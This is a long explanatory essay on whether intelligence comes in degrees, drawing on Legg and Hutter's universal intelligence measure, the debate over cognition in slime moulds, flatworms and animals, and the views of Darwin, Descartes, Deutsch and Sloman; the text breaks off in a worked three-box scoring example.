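# Degrees of Intelligence: Measuring a System's Capacity to Act on Itself and Its Environment, and Where Moral Agency Begins

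## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers most commonly define intelligence as a system's ability to reach goals by acting on its surroundings. Adults appear to have more of it than toddlers, dogs more than earthworms, and stones none. Psychologists, computer scientists and philosophers have asked whether such comparisons reflect different amounts of a single quantity, and whether that quantity can be measured. People also hold one another morally responsible for their actions, but they don't hold earthworms or stones responsible. This may be because a being becomes responsible for its actions once it has enough intelligence.

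### Systems, goals and agents

A system is the thing under assessment, and its environment is everything outside the boundary that the assessor draws around it. This definition includes animals and rocks. Engineers often use "system" more narrowly, and Molina (2026), in *What Is an Intelligent System?*, reserves it for artifacts that people build from parts for a purpose. Molina's main example, a self-driving car, is a system in both senses. Its environment is the road network, including traffic lights, pedestrians and other vehicles. The car observes that environment through cameras and other sensors and acts by driving, which also affects what the people around it do. An action is something a system does that can change the state of things, usually things outside it. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, allow environments ranging from a large, complex world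 to a game of tic-tac-toe.

A goal is a set of outcomes, or a ranking of outcomes, toward which a system's behaviour tends. The car's goal is to arrive at the passenger's address, and its outcomes can be ranked because a quick, safe and cheap arrival is better than a slow one. Goals cause more difficulty than the other terms. A tester can explain the goal of a test to a person, but, as Legg and Hutter point out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), even a dog or a cat has to be guided by rewards instead. The choice of goal also determines which systems count as most intelligent. Legg and Hutter remark that if success meant leaving the most offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth.

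Agency is a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal by its own action. A canoeist and a log may drift to the same riverbank, but only the canoeist could have steered to the opposite bank. In computer science, the word "agent" covers anything that observes and acts in this way, and Molina notes that researchers now describe systems as more or less "agentic". Calling a system an agent in this sense makes no moral claim about it. A moral agent, such as an adult who breaks a promise, is a being whose actions can be morally right or wrong. On most views, others can also hold a moral agent responsible for those actions. A moral patient is a being that can be wronged. A newborn baby is a moral patient because hurting it is wrong, but it is not yet a moral agent because its own actions can't be morally right or wrong.

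Five systems, running from the plainly unintelligent to the plainly intelligent, show how the terms apply.

| System | Environment | What it does there | Goal an observer might ascribe | What it changes in itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rock | A hillside | Presses on the ground; rolls after a push | None that helps to explain its motion | Warms, cracks and wears, and corrects none of it |
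| Thermostat | A room and its heater | Switches the heater on and off | A steady temperature | The position of a switch |
| Amoeba seeking food | Pond water | Crawls toward prey and engulfs it | Feeding and survival | Its shape; it also grows and repairs damage |
| Chess program | A board and an opponent | Makes legal moves | Winning | Its working memory during a search, never its rules |
| Adult human | The physical and social world | Builds, talks, trades, fights and much else | Many, some of them in conflict | Skills, beliefs, plans, habits and some goals |

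Several entries in the table are disputable, including whether a thermostat has a goal. The line between rock and amoeba looks firmer. *Does Consciousness Come in Degrees?*, an essay from the Institute of Art and Ideas, distinguishes all living things from rocks by their selective responses to their immediate environment, though it treats viruses as a borderline case and leaves open whether an amoeba perceives anything. The chess program is an ordinary one that searches possible continuations by fixed rules and does not learn from its games. It can only play chess, though it may beat every human player.

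### What the definitions of intelligence share

"Reaching goals by acting on one's surroundings" is one definition of intelligence among many. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter list 71: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. They find three recurring features. Intelligence belongs to an individual agent that interacts with an environment, it relates to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combine these into their own definition, by which an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

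Legg and Hutter reached that definition partly by interpreting earlier ones. Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test in 1905, described intelligence as the faculty of adapting oneself to circumstances. The psychologist W. F. Dearborn described it as the capacity to profit by experience. Neither mentions a goal, but profiting requires some standard of what counts as profit, and Legg and Hutter take that standard to be a goal. The last part of their definition similarly draws on the earlier emphasis on learning. An agent that knew its environment completely in advance would have nothing to learn, so intelligence must concern a range of situations that the agent cannot wholly anticipate.

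The definitions agree less than this result suggests. The word "goal" occurs in nine of the 18 definitions by AI researchers (one of them Legg and Hutter's own), in two of the 35 by psychologists and in none of the 18 from dictionaries and groups. Half of the definitions from dictionaries and groups mention learning, understanding or reasoning but no environment, situation or problem. Legg and Hutter also picked the ten definitions that *Universal Intelligence* starts from for their similar perspective. The collection is good evidence that most definitions are compatible with the shared core, but weaker evidence that the people who wrote them would have accepted that core as a definition.

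A statement with 52 expert signatories describes intelligence as a general mental capability that involves reasoning, planning, abstract thought and quick learning. Legg and Hutter regard these as capacities that produce success, and define intelligence by that success, whichever capacities produce it. A comparison of amoebas with chess programs needs a definition like this, which does not depend on human psychology. But the definition counts success reached through understanding the same as success reached by other means, such as the brute-force search that computers largely use to play chess. Anyone who thinks that how a system succeeds is part of its intelligence will find the definition too broad.

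Some definitions of intelligence don't suit this question well. The psychologist Lewis Terman equated intelligence with abstract thinking, but Legg and Hutter object that this only moves the problem to defining abstract thinking. V. A. C. Henmon defined it as the capacity for knowledge together with the knowledge possessed, which seems to count a library as intelligent. Edwin Boring held that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, replies that this excludes cats, infants and anyone who cannot read the test.

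Later writers have not settled on the same core either. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) also starts from established definitions, five of them, but extracts four properties of the agent: motivation, the ability to predict the results of actions, a grasp of causality, and learning from experience. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) departs further, basing intelligence on a property of analogy because it holds that Legg and Hutter's formula mainly describes goal-directed decision-making. Chen reviews six candidates and prefers the ability to predict, but finds that prediction alone does not explain the link to behaviour and benefit. For example, a system could foresee every storm, never take shelter, and gain nothing from its predictions. Chen therefore adds a second ability, benefiting from one's predictions, which makes success part of the definition again.

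No experiment could show which of these definitions is true. Chen uses the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's idea of explication, which means replacing a loose everyday concept with an exact one for scientific use. For example, "fish" once included whales, but zoologists adopted a narrower concept that served them better, and losing some everyday uses did not count against it. An explication is judged by its similarity to the old concept, its exactness, its fruitfulness (how many general laws it helps to state) and, less importantly, its simplicity. Success at goals across many environments is good enough as a working definition of intelligence because it is reasonably similar to the everyday concept and exact enough for people to have written formulas for it.

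### Three questions about degree

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, added to his definition of intelligence that its kinds and degrees vary among people, many animals and some machines. The question "Does intelligence have degrees?" combines three questions, one about ranking, one about amounts and one about the word "intelligent", and answering one does not answer the others.

A ranking only puts systems in order. Chen, again following Carnap, separates concepts that sort things into classes ("intelligent"), concepts that compare them ("more intelligent") and concepts that attach a number (IQ). Comparison is easy at the extremes, since a human outranks a thermostat by any sensible standard, but much harder in the middle. The chess program wins at chess, and the amoeba finds food in a pond that nobody has divided into discrete positions for it. Without a reason to give one achievement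 more weight, neither system ranks higher, but that does not make them equal. A ranking may therefore order some pairs of systems and not others.

Suppose that someone ranks all five systems: rock, thermostat, amoeba, chess program, human. Rizza (2025), in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*, describes how to convert a person's preference ranking of a finite set of items into positive numbers in the same order. But the scores 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 fit the ranking of the five systems, and so do 1, 2, 3, 4, 1,000, so we can't tell from the ranking whether the human is slightly or enormously ahead of the chess program. IQ has a related limitation. Modern testers fit the scores to a bell curve with a mean of 100, so, as Legg and Hutter stress, an IQ score shows a person's standing relative to a group.

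If there is an amount of intelligence, the sizes of differences in intelligence mean something. The claim that this amount varies without gaps is stronger. It means that there is always another possible amount between any two, as there is with volumes of water. Intelligence could also be a quantity that comes in steps, like the number of children in a family.

A term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a man 1.8 metres in height, who is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. Measuring him again would not settle the matter. Vague words give rise to the sorites paradox, an argument that moves by small steps from a truth to an absurdity. A one-day-old human is a child; if someone is a child on one day, that person is still a child on the next; therefore a person 36,500 days old is a child. The steps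 in this argument are whole days, so a word can be vague even when the underlying scale is discrete. A term can also be precise when the scale is continuous. Weight varies smoothly, but "heavier than 70 kilograms" has a sharp boundary. Borderline cases of "intelligent" are therefore no evidence that intelligence itself varies smoothly.

The comparative "more intelligent" may avoid the vagueness of "intelligent". Silk's *Comparative Vagueness* reports that linguists commonly assume "taller" is not vague, since it only orders things. If the same held for "more intelligent", systems could be ranked exactly even though "intelligent" is vague. The amoeba and the chess program give some reason to doubt this, because "more intelligent" appears to involve several dimensions, whereas "taller" involves only height.

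Vagueness also differs from ambiguity. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, and the answer depends on whether "intelligent" means quick to learn or capable now. A speaker can resolve that ambiguity by saying which meaning they intend, but this doesn't settle borderline cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a speaker cannot make "child" literally mean anyone under eighteen just by intending it. Ranking, sudden jumps and vagueness are separate questions, so someone could consistently hold that every system has a place in the ranking, that intelligence jumps when language arrives, and that "intelligent" still has borderline cases.

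### Acting on oneself

Most of the definitions so far concern success in the outside world, but one in Legg and Hutter's collection also includes changes to oneself. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* of 2006 describes intelligence as effective adaptation to the environment, which one may achieve by changing the environment, finding a new one or changing oneself. A person who is cold can light a fire, move somewhere warmer or get used to the cold. Healing, learning and revising a plan are all changes to oneself, and a measure of success in the outside world captures them poorly.

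Learning is the mildest case. In the standard model, an agent and its environment exchange signals, and an observer sees only those signals. A change inside the agent becomes visible later, if it improves what the agent does. Two chess programs might play identical moves through an entire game even though only one of them adjusts its rules after every defeat. Ordinary intelligence tests can miss the same difference. Legg and Hutter call them static because they test knowledge and one-off problem solving, so someone with a great capacity to learn but little schooling may do badly on them. A dynamic test would set a series of problems, give feedback after each attempt and record the improvement. It would also have to account for speed, since even blind trial and error may reach the answer given unlimited time.

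Healing is an odder case because it succeeds by returning a system to its earlier state. An amoeba that reseals a torn membrane may be no better at finding food than it was before the injury, but it has preserved itself. A score that counted only changes to the environment would not capture this.

People revise their goals as well as their plans, and a new goal changes the standard for measuring success. A student who gives up on becoming a concert pianist and takes up gardening has failed by the old standard but may be thriving by the new one. Legg and Hutter face an extreme version of this problem in their framework, where the goal is to collect as much reward as possible. An agent with complete control over its rewards could give itself the maximum forever, which would make its score meaningless, so they keep the reward outside the agent. This protects the measure but leaves out the ability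 to change one's own goals, which adults use whenever they decide what to care about.

The same ability is one reason a measure might matter for moral agency. When an adult and a toddler each shove someone, people blame the adult and excuse the toddler. When asked why, they tend to say the adult could have foreseen the fall, held back, or worked on a bad temper years ago. Some of that is control over the surroundings and some is control over oneself. A measure that captured both might help with beings about whom people's intuitions are unclear, such as a ten-year-old or a chimpanzee. It might also fail to help, since people don't blame the chess program for anything even though it can outplay any adult.

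## Is there a continuum between unintelligent and intelligent systems?

Writers disagree about what lies between a thermostat and a human. Some hold that systems differ only in degree, so a long enough series of intermediate cases would lead from the thermostat to the human without a jump. Others see a single jump, which they usually place between humans and everything else. Aaron Sloman, a British philosopher and computer scientist, proposed that there are many jumps, none of which separates systems with minds from systems without them.

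The disagreement is partly about which systems to compare. A wide gap could separate living species even if their ancestors formed a smooth series, because the intermediate forms may have died out. The set of possible systems is larger still, since it includes machines that nobody has built and animals that never evolved. Many of these writers also use "cognition" or "mind" where this discussion uses "intelligence". The biologist Michael Levin, for example, uses "cognition" for every degree of adaptive information processing and problem-solving, which comes close to the working definition of intelligence as success at goals.

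### Differences of degree

Darwin gave the best-known statement of the continuum view in *Descent of Man* (1871). He held that human and animal minds differ immensely in degree but not in kind, and he used two insects to show how large a difference of degree can be. A young female scale insect fixes its mouthparts to a plant, sucks the sap and never moves again. Worker ants build nests, post sentries, make roads and tunnels, and keep aphids much as farmers keep cows. Darwin thought this difference greater than the one between humans and the highest mammals, yet no naturalist had put the two insects in separate classes. Other insects fill the gap between them, and Darwin attributed the lack of living species between humans and apes to extinction. But he added that the insects' difference was "of a somewhat different kind" from the human one, which suggests that mental differences do not all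 lie on a single scale.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett made gradualism a general policy. In *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013), he recommends saying that a simple mechanism "sorta" remembers or wants something, and he describes a complex mind as many such mechanisms working together. He also retells a puzzle by the philosopher David Sanford. Every mammal had a mammal for a mother, but only finitely many mammals have existed, so it seems that there can't have been any. Dennett answers that a long series of intermediate animals connects mammals to their reptile-like ancestors, and that there was no first mammal.

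Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)*, extends the continuum to tissues and single cells. He thinks looking for a clear line between true cognition and mere physics is hopeless, because a continuous series of ancestors connects every animal that has a mind with much simpler creatures. Engineers can also now combine living tissue and machinery in any proportion, so they can build an intermediate case between any two systems on opposite sides of a proposed line. Levin (2023), in *Bioelectric networks*, adds that every person goes through a similar change in one lifetime, from an egg cell to an adult who reasons about imaginary worlds.

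Levin places a system on this continuum by asking which methods change its behaviour most efficiently. Changing what a clock does requires altering its parts. A thermostat only needs a new setting, a dog responds to rewards, and a person often responds to reasons. Only experiments can show which method works best on a given system, so Levin does not judge a system in advance by its origin or material.

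### Small steps and borderline cases

The close resemblance between parents and offspring doesn't prove that intelligence grew by small amounts. Inheritance limits how much an organism's structure changes in one generation. It limits the change in capacity only if small changes in structure always produce small changes in capacity, and ancestry alone doesn't show that they do.

A tiny change in the structure of a programming language can have an enormous effect. If every loop must run a number of times fixed before the loop starts, there are some functions that no program in the language can compute, however long it is. If the language also allows a loop to run until some condition holds, it can compute anything that any computer can, given enough memory and time. Perhaps nothing like this ever happened in the evolution of brains, but finding out would require knowing how brains work, not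 just that evolution proceeds by small steps.

Levin's argument from hybrids has a different weakness. He asks how many living cells a robot must contain before the cells' cognition belongs to the whole machine, and he takes the question to show that binary categories are futile. But salt and sugar are different substances, even though they mix in any proportion and no exact proportion marks where the mixture stops being salty and becomes sweet. Hybrids refute the claim that every possible being falls definitely on one side of a line, but they leave open whether the beings at the two ends differ in kind. Mammals really do differ from reptiles, even though there was no first mammal. Hybrids might even help to locate a difference, since an experimenter could add or remove one component at a time and see which capacities change.

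Levin also holds that saying a system knows things differs from saying it "knows" them, in scare quotes, only in how useful the description is. Usefulness comes in degrees, but this doesn't show that knowing does. A model that treats a whale as a fish predicts its swimming fairly well and its breathing badly, yet the whale isn't partly a fish. The continuum view therefore needs evidence about what simple systems can do.

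### Problem-solving without a brain

Much of that evidence concerns the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*. Vallverdú, Castro and colleagues (2017), in *Slime mould*, describe its feeding stage as a single cell with many nuclei. The cell can grow to tens of centimetres across and spreads over its food sources as a network of tubes. It has no neurons. Thousands of linked chemical oscillators inside it drive the contractions that move fluid through the tubes.

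In one experiment, researchers from Japan and Hungary put a slime mould at one end of a maze and oat flakes at the other. It grew into every corridor, found the oats, withdrew from the dead ends and concentrated its body along a single path. This path was the shortest of four possible routes every time, according to Scientific American's *Brains are not required when it comes to thinking and solving problems*. The same researchers later arranged oat flakes to represent the population around Tokyo, and the slime mould formed a passable map of the city's subway. The slime mould achieved a goal in both experiments, though a simple rule might explain how: tubes that carry more fluid thicken and the others shrink. Vallverdú and colleagues also note that slime moulds solve problems in geometry or logic only when someone has encoded the data as attractive and repellent substances, so the experimenters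 did part of the problem-solving.

Audrey Dussutour of France's National Center for Scientific Research tested whether slime moulds can learn. She placed oatmeal at the far end of a bridge lined with caffeine, which slime moulds avoid. They held back for days, crossed once they were hungry enough, and soon lost their aversion. This is habituation, the fading of a response to something that repeatedly proves harmless, and it is among the simplest kinds of learning. Fatigue in the cell's chemical sensors could produce a similar effect for a while. But Scientific American reports that the slime moulds kept the memory through a year of suspended animation, which is probably too long for fatigue to explain.

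Levin's laboratory ran a related test on planarians, flatworms that have a small brain but can grow a new one. The worms normally avoid rough surfaces. One group learned to cross a ridged dish for drops of liver, while a comparison group got liver in smooth dishes. The researchers cut off all the heads, waited two weeks for new ones to grow, and put every worm in a ridged dish with liver in the middle. Worms trained in ridged dishes went for the food sooner. Some trace of the training had therefore survived outside the brain, but it may have been only a change in how nerves in the rest of the body responded to rough floors, rather than a memory of the reward.

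Levin counts the growth of bodies as problem-solving too. His team disrupted the development of frog embryos to produce tadpoles with eyes, mouths and nostrils in the wrong places. As the tadpoles became frogs, these parts moved by unusual routes to roughly where they belonged. Levin takes this to satisfy William James's description of intelligence as reaching the same goal by different means. A fixed sequence of movements would have produced a frog with misplaced parts, so the result shows that the tissue corrects errors. A thermostat also corrects errors from many starting points, but the tissue at least coordinates more parts and can repair more kinds of error.

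### Objections to cognition in cells

Such experiments have started what Robert Chis-Ciure and Michael Levin call the "cognition wars". In *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, they defend the continuum against three critics and try to quantify cellular intelligence by comparing the resources an organism's behaviour uses with those a blind search would use.

The philosopher Fred Adams objects that enthusiasts shift between different meanings of words such as "memory" and "decision". He thinks genuine cognition involves representations that are about something, can be false, and present their object under one aspect and not another. For example, somebody can believe that the morning star is bright without believing that the evening star is, though both are Venus. Chis-Ciure and Levin reply that flatworms have basic versions of these properties. A pattern of voltages across the worm's body specifies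 how many heads it will grow after an injury. When Levin used drugs to give the tail the voltage of a head, the worm looked normal until he cut it in two, and then the front half grew a second head instead of a tail. The pattern had stored a body plan that differed from the worm's current body. Cells can also misread such patterns and build the wrong anatomy.

This reply deals with falsehood better than with aspects, because nothing in the flatworm case shows cells treating one thing differently under two descriptions. A thermostat's setting also specifies a temperature that the room doesn't yet have, so if a stored target is enough for representation, thermostats have representations. Levin can accept that, since he wants a continuum that begins very low. Adams would presumably take it as proof that the word "representation" has lost its meaning. Vallverdú and colleagues try to avoid the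 comparison by saying that slime moulds, unlike thermostats, evaluate their surroundings, but they also describe the slime mould's behaviour as a direct consequence of its interaction with chemical gradients.

The philosopher Carrie Figdor objects to how freely researchers ascribe psychological functions to distant species. Biologists identify traits partly by their evolutionary history. A bat's wing and a fly's wing do the same job, but they are different traits because they evolved separately, and the same may be true of memory in a mouse and "memory" in a slime mould. Chis-Ciure and Levin answer that a claim about a system's cognition is a claim about which ways of interacting with it work, and that such claims are justified when they lead to discoveries. This is a reasonable defence of a research method but a weaker defence of the continuum, because a scale has to measure the same quantity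 at both ends, and a comparison can be fruitful even if the things compared are different.

Loy and colleagues (2021) raise an empirical objection. They reviewed experiments on associative learning, in which an organism comes to connect two events, as Pavlov's dogs connected a sound with food. For the bacterium *E. coli*, the single-celled *Paramecium aurelia* and *Physarum*, they found clear limitations and results that at least partly failed to replicate. Chis-Ciure and Levin agree that such experiments are difficult, and cite the behavioural ecologist Lars Chittka, who sees no clear boundary between cognition and simpler processes. Chittka points out that circuits that handle simple associations can also learn rules, such as responding when exactly one of two signals is present. But he was discussing neural circuits, so his remark can't substitute for evidence from cells without neurons.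 Loy and colleagues' criticism applies less to the caffeine experiment, since habituation requires no association. There is good evidence for simple learning and flexible error correction outside brains, but the evidence for associative learning in single cells is still weak.

### A break at language or relations

René Descartes argued that humans differ in kind from all other animals, a view Darwin rejected more than two centuries later. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), Descartes imagined machines that looked and moved like people and proposed two tests for distinguishing them from real people. He argued that a machine might utter words but could never arrange them to reply sensibly to whatever anyone said to it. It might also do some things better than any person, but it would fail at others because it would need a special arrangement of parts for each kind of action, whereas reason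 is a universal instrument that works in every situation. Descartes thought animals also failed both tests.

Computers have undermined both tests. Chatbots now reply sensibly to most of what people say to them. One computer can also run any number of programs without a change to its hardware, which undermines the second test's premise that each kind of action needs its own arrangement of parts. Anyone who still wants to defend a single break between unintelligent and intelligent systems needs a more exact account of what sets the intelligent ones apart.

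In *Darwin's mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) locate the discontinuity between human and animal minds in reasoning about relations. Young children understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, though nests and doghouses look nothing alike. Penn and colleagues argue that other animals learn about relations they can perceive but do not reason systematically about relations between relations. They compare the human ability to a physical symbol system, the computer scientist Allen Newell's term for a system that builds structures out of symbols. Such a system can separate a role from whatever fills it, so it can represent both "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" by switching the animals' roles.

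Some laboratory results seem to count against Penn and colleagues. In the relational matching task, an animal that sees two identical objects, AA, must choose BB over CD, and an animal that sees two different objects, EF, must choose GH over JJ. Chimpanzees, three orangutans and a gorilla have passed this test, and baboons and pigeons have passed versions with more objects. Penn and colleagues reply that an animal could pass without any concept of sameness, by estimating how varied each display looks and choosing the one with similar variety.

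Entropy, a measure of variety, makes this explanation testable. For a display in which each type of icon i makes up a share pᵢ of the total, the entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. Sixteen identical icons have an entropy of 0 bits, and sixteen different icons have 4 bits. Two identical icons also have 0 bits, but two different icons have only 1 bit and are harder to tell from an identical pair. Joël Fagot and colleagues trained two baboons and two people on displays of 16 icons, then cut the sample display to two icons. The people did about as well as before. The baboons stayed as accurate on "same" trials but fell to chance on "different" trials, as the entropy explanation predicts.

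The result explains how two baboons solved one task, which is not enough to support a theory about all nonhuman animals. Penn and colleagues review many other tasks, but commentators offered other explanations for the apparent gap. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, suggests that animals might reason better about relations if they had the experiences that prepare children to do so, though nobody yet knows what these are. Suddendorf (2008) returns to Darwin's explanation that the gap looks sharp because all the closely related hominids have died out. He also thinks it is too early to attribute the whole difference to a single trait.

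Penn and colleagues accept that evolution contains no unbridgeable gaps, and they describe their discontinuity as a difference in how closely humans and animals approximate a symbol system. Their position is therefore closer to Darwin's than their paper's title suggests. Both sides could agree that living humans are far ahead of living apes at this kind of reasoning and that extinct hominids were probably somewhere in between.

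### Explanation as all or nothing

The physicist David Deutsch (2019) reserves the word "thinking" for processes that can create explanatory knowledge. According to The Deep Dish's review of *The Beginning of Infinity*, he believes that a being either has this ability or lacks it, and that a being with it faces no limit on what it can explain.

Deutsch gives part of his argument in *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who asks why machines could not become fundamentally more intelligent than people. Deutsch answers that the brain is a universal computer that can run any program, limited only by speed and memory, and that people can extend both with machines. If aliens had hardware that let them grasp an idea no human could, he argues, that hardware could only compute, so a device that ran the same computation could let a human grasp the idea too.

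If the argument works, it shows that people's explanatory ability has no ceiling, at least with enough extra hardware. It doesn't rule out intermediate levels between people and systems with no explanatory ability. Patel raises this possibility with the example of a cat that climbs onto a countertop and jumps at a door handle, as though testing a theory about how the door opens. Deutsch replies that a sophisticated inherited program can produce new behaviour in new surroundings, as when a wolf chases a rabbit through trees it has never seen. This is plausible for cats, but the same reply could explain away any animal's partial success, which makes the claim that partial explanatory ability cannot exist very hard to test.

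Recent results in AI offer a harder case. In 2000 the mathematician Alain Connes described the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems with a million-dollar reward each, as "totally inaccessible to computers". Mint's *AI's mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory* reports that in September 2026 an OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve one of them, the Navier-Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis about the zeros of the zeta function, found with the company's model Claude. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable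 travesty of slop".

Deutsch's defenders could say that Claude proved the theorem without explaining it. The mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł complained that the proof does not answer "why?", and *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, in The New Indian Express, quotes Terence Tao as saying that mathematicians had learned almost no mathematics from it. But these remarks concern what people have learned so far. An unreadable proof might come from a search without understanding, or from an understanding that nobody has yet put into human terms, and its length doesn't show which.

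Deutsch has accepted a stricter test, described in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. An AI would convince him if it solved quantum gravity and explained why it chose that problem and how it found the solution. The Riemann proof does not meet this standard, since the problem was already famous and a mathematician worked on it alongside Claude. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, quotes the head of Google DeepMind drawing a similar distinction. He said in January 2026 that inventing a theory like general relativity is much harder than settling a conjecture. He thought the systems of the time were nowhere near inventing such a theory, though he said this months before either of the Millennium results.

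If Claude has explanatory ability, Deutsch's theory implies that it could explain anything, given enough time and memory. AI's progress in mathematics has not brought such general ability all at once. In *Grant Sanderson*, Patel recalls asking Sanderson, a mathematics educator, in 2023 whether an AI that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad could do anything a human can. Sanderson expected the gold medal to be one more benchmark. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in 2025, and Patel concluded in 2026 that Sanderson had been right.

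If Claude lacks explanatory ability, a system without it has helped to settle a question that mathematicians had failed to answer for 167 years. The break between systems that can explain and systems that can't would then be real but would matter less than Deutsch supposes, because intelligence, in the sense of success at goals, would extend far on both sides of it. The proof makes his break a poor place to draw the line between intelligent and unintelligent systems, though it doesn't refute him.

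### Many breaks

In his 1984 paper *The structure of the space of possible minds*, Sloman concluded that "the space is not a continuum, nor is it a dichotomy" (quoted in Mind Matters, 2022). He treated humans, animals and machines as behaving systems that use different kinds of mechanism. A device without memory has none, rather than a very small amount, and adding some makes a new kind of device. The next mechanism added may be unrelated to memory, so the discontinuities need not form a single sequence.

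A comparison of a few systems shows how this might work.

| System | Learns from repeated experience | Tries out actions internally before acting | Repairs its own body | Reasons about relations between relations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermostat | No | No | No | No |
| Slime mould | Yes, by habituation | No good evidence | Yes | No good evidence |
| Ordinary chess program | No | Yes | No | No |
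| Baboon | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Disputed |
| Adult human | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The slime mould finds its way through a maze by growing into every corridor, whereas the chess program tries out moves in memory without making them. If one system outranks another only when it has all the same capacities and at least one more, the human outranks every other system in the table and the thermostat comes last. The slime mould and the chess program cannot be ranked against each other because each has a capacity the other lacks, so the ranking is partial, as the earlier comparison of the amoeba and the chess program suggested. Systems can still differ in degree within a column, since one chess program may look further ahead than another and one slime mould may habituate faster.

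Sloman's view fits the evidence better than its rivals. It allows for learning without neurons, a large human lead in reasoning about relations, and a machine that excels at proofs but lags elsewhere. It also risks being too easy to satisfy, since any two programs that differ by one instruction differ discretely, and nobody would count each instruction as a break in intelligence. Such a break should change what a system can achieve across many situations, as the open-ended loop does for a programming language. Some columns may also belong together, since Chittka's point about neural circuits suggests that simple association and rule learning could be two uses of one mechanism.

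Differences in design do not rule out a common measure. Birds and aircraft fly by different mechanisms, but both have a speed. An intelligence score could likewise count only what a system achieves, provided that someone can say which achievements to count and how much weight to give each.

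## Scoring a system by its success across many environments

Legg and Hutter propose scoring a system by its success in every environment that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments given more weight. The score, which they call universal intelligence, turns their informal definition of intelligence into a formula. Chen places that definition among the closest to a consensus. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, and its value depends on a technical choice on which there is no agreement. It is still the most general measure of this kind, and several later proposals either approximate it or were made in reaction against it.

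### Building the score

The agent and its environment take turns. The environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. Legg and Hutter give the example of a game in which the player guesses how many of two coins will land heads, sees how they land, and receives a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins, the best plan is to guess 1 every time, which is right half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, a good player notices after some rounds and changes the guess.

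A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or the probability of each action, for every possible history of observations, rewards and actions. Universal intelligence is a score for policies, so a policy gets the same score whether a computer program or a person at a keyboard carries it out.

To measure success in a single environment, one could simply add up the rewards, but the answer would depend on when one stopped counting. Suppose that one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle, while another explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per cycle. After 100 cycles the quick agent leads by 90 to 36. After 1,000 cycles the explorer leads by 936 to 900. Researchers often deal with this by discounting later rewards at a fixed rate, but then the ranking depends on the rate. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose total reward can never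 exceed 1, which builds the timing into each environment. The agent's expected success in an environment is then its average total reward there:

V(π, μ) = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1

Here π is the policy, μ is the environment, rᵢ is the reward in cycle i, and E is the average over all the ways the interaction could go, weighted by how likely each one is.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter weight them by description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that simulates the environment on some chosen computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has a short description because a simple loop can print it. A typical random string of the same length has no description much shorter than itself. If ℓ(μ) is the description length of environment μ, its weight is 2^(−ℓ(μ)), so each extra bit halves the weight.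 The universal intelligence of a policy is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments that respect the limit on rewards.

The preference for short descriptions comes from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, and its fifth value is 58, but intelligence tests count only 10 as correct. Legg and Hutter want to reward agents for expecting simple patterns, even though this sometimes leads to disaster. In one example, a questioner points to one ten-dollar note after another and asks "Yes or no?" The player soon learns that "yes" wins the note. In the thirteenth round, "yes" gets the player shot. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say "no" and live, but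 Legg and Hutter hold that "yes" was still the intelligent answer.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without Occam's razor, the formula would need another way to weight the environments, and a small example shows how much a system's score depends on those weights.

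### Three boxes

Suppose only three environments exist, each a box with two buttons. The agent earns a reward in box A by pressing the left button, in box B by pressing the right one, and in box C by pressing the one it did not press last time. The boxes' description lengths are 1, 2 and 3 bits, so their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The table gives the share of the available reward that three policies collect in each box, followed by their scores.

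| Policy | Box A | Box B | Box C | Score with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | Score with weights 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed: always press left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Random: press either button by chance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4375 | 0.4375 |
| Learner: try things out, then repeat what pays | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7875 | 0.7875 |

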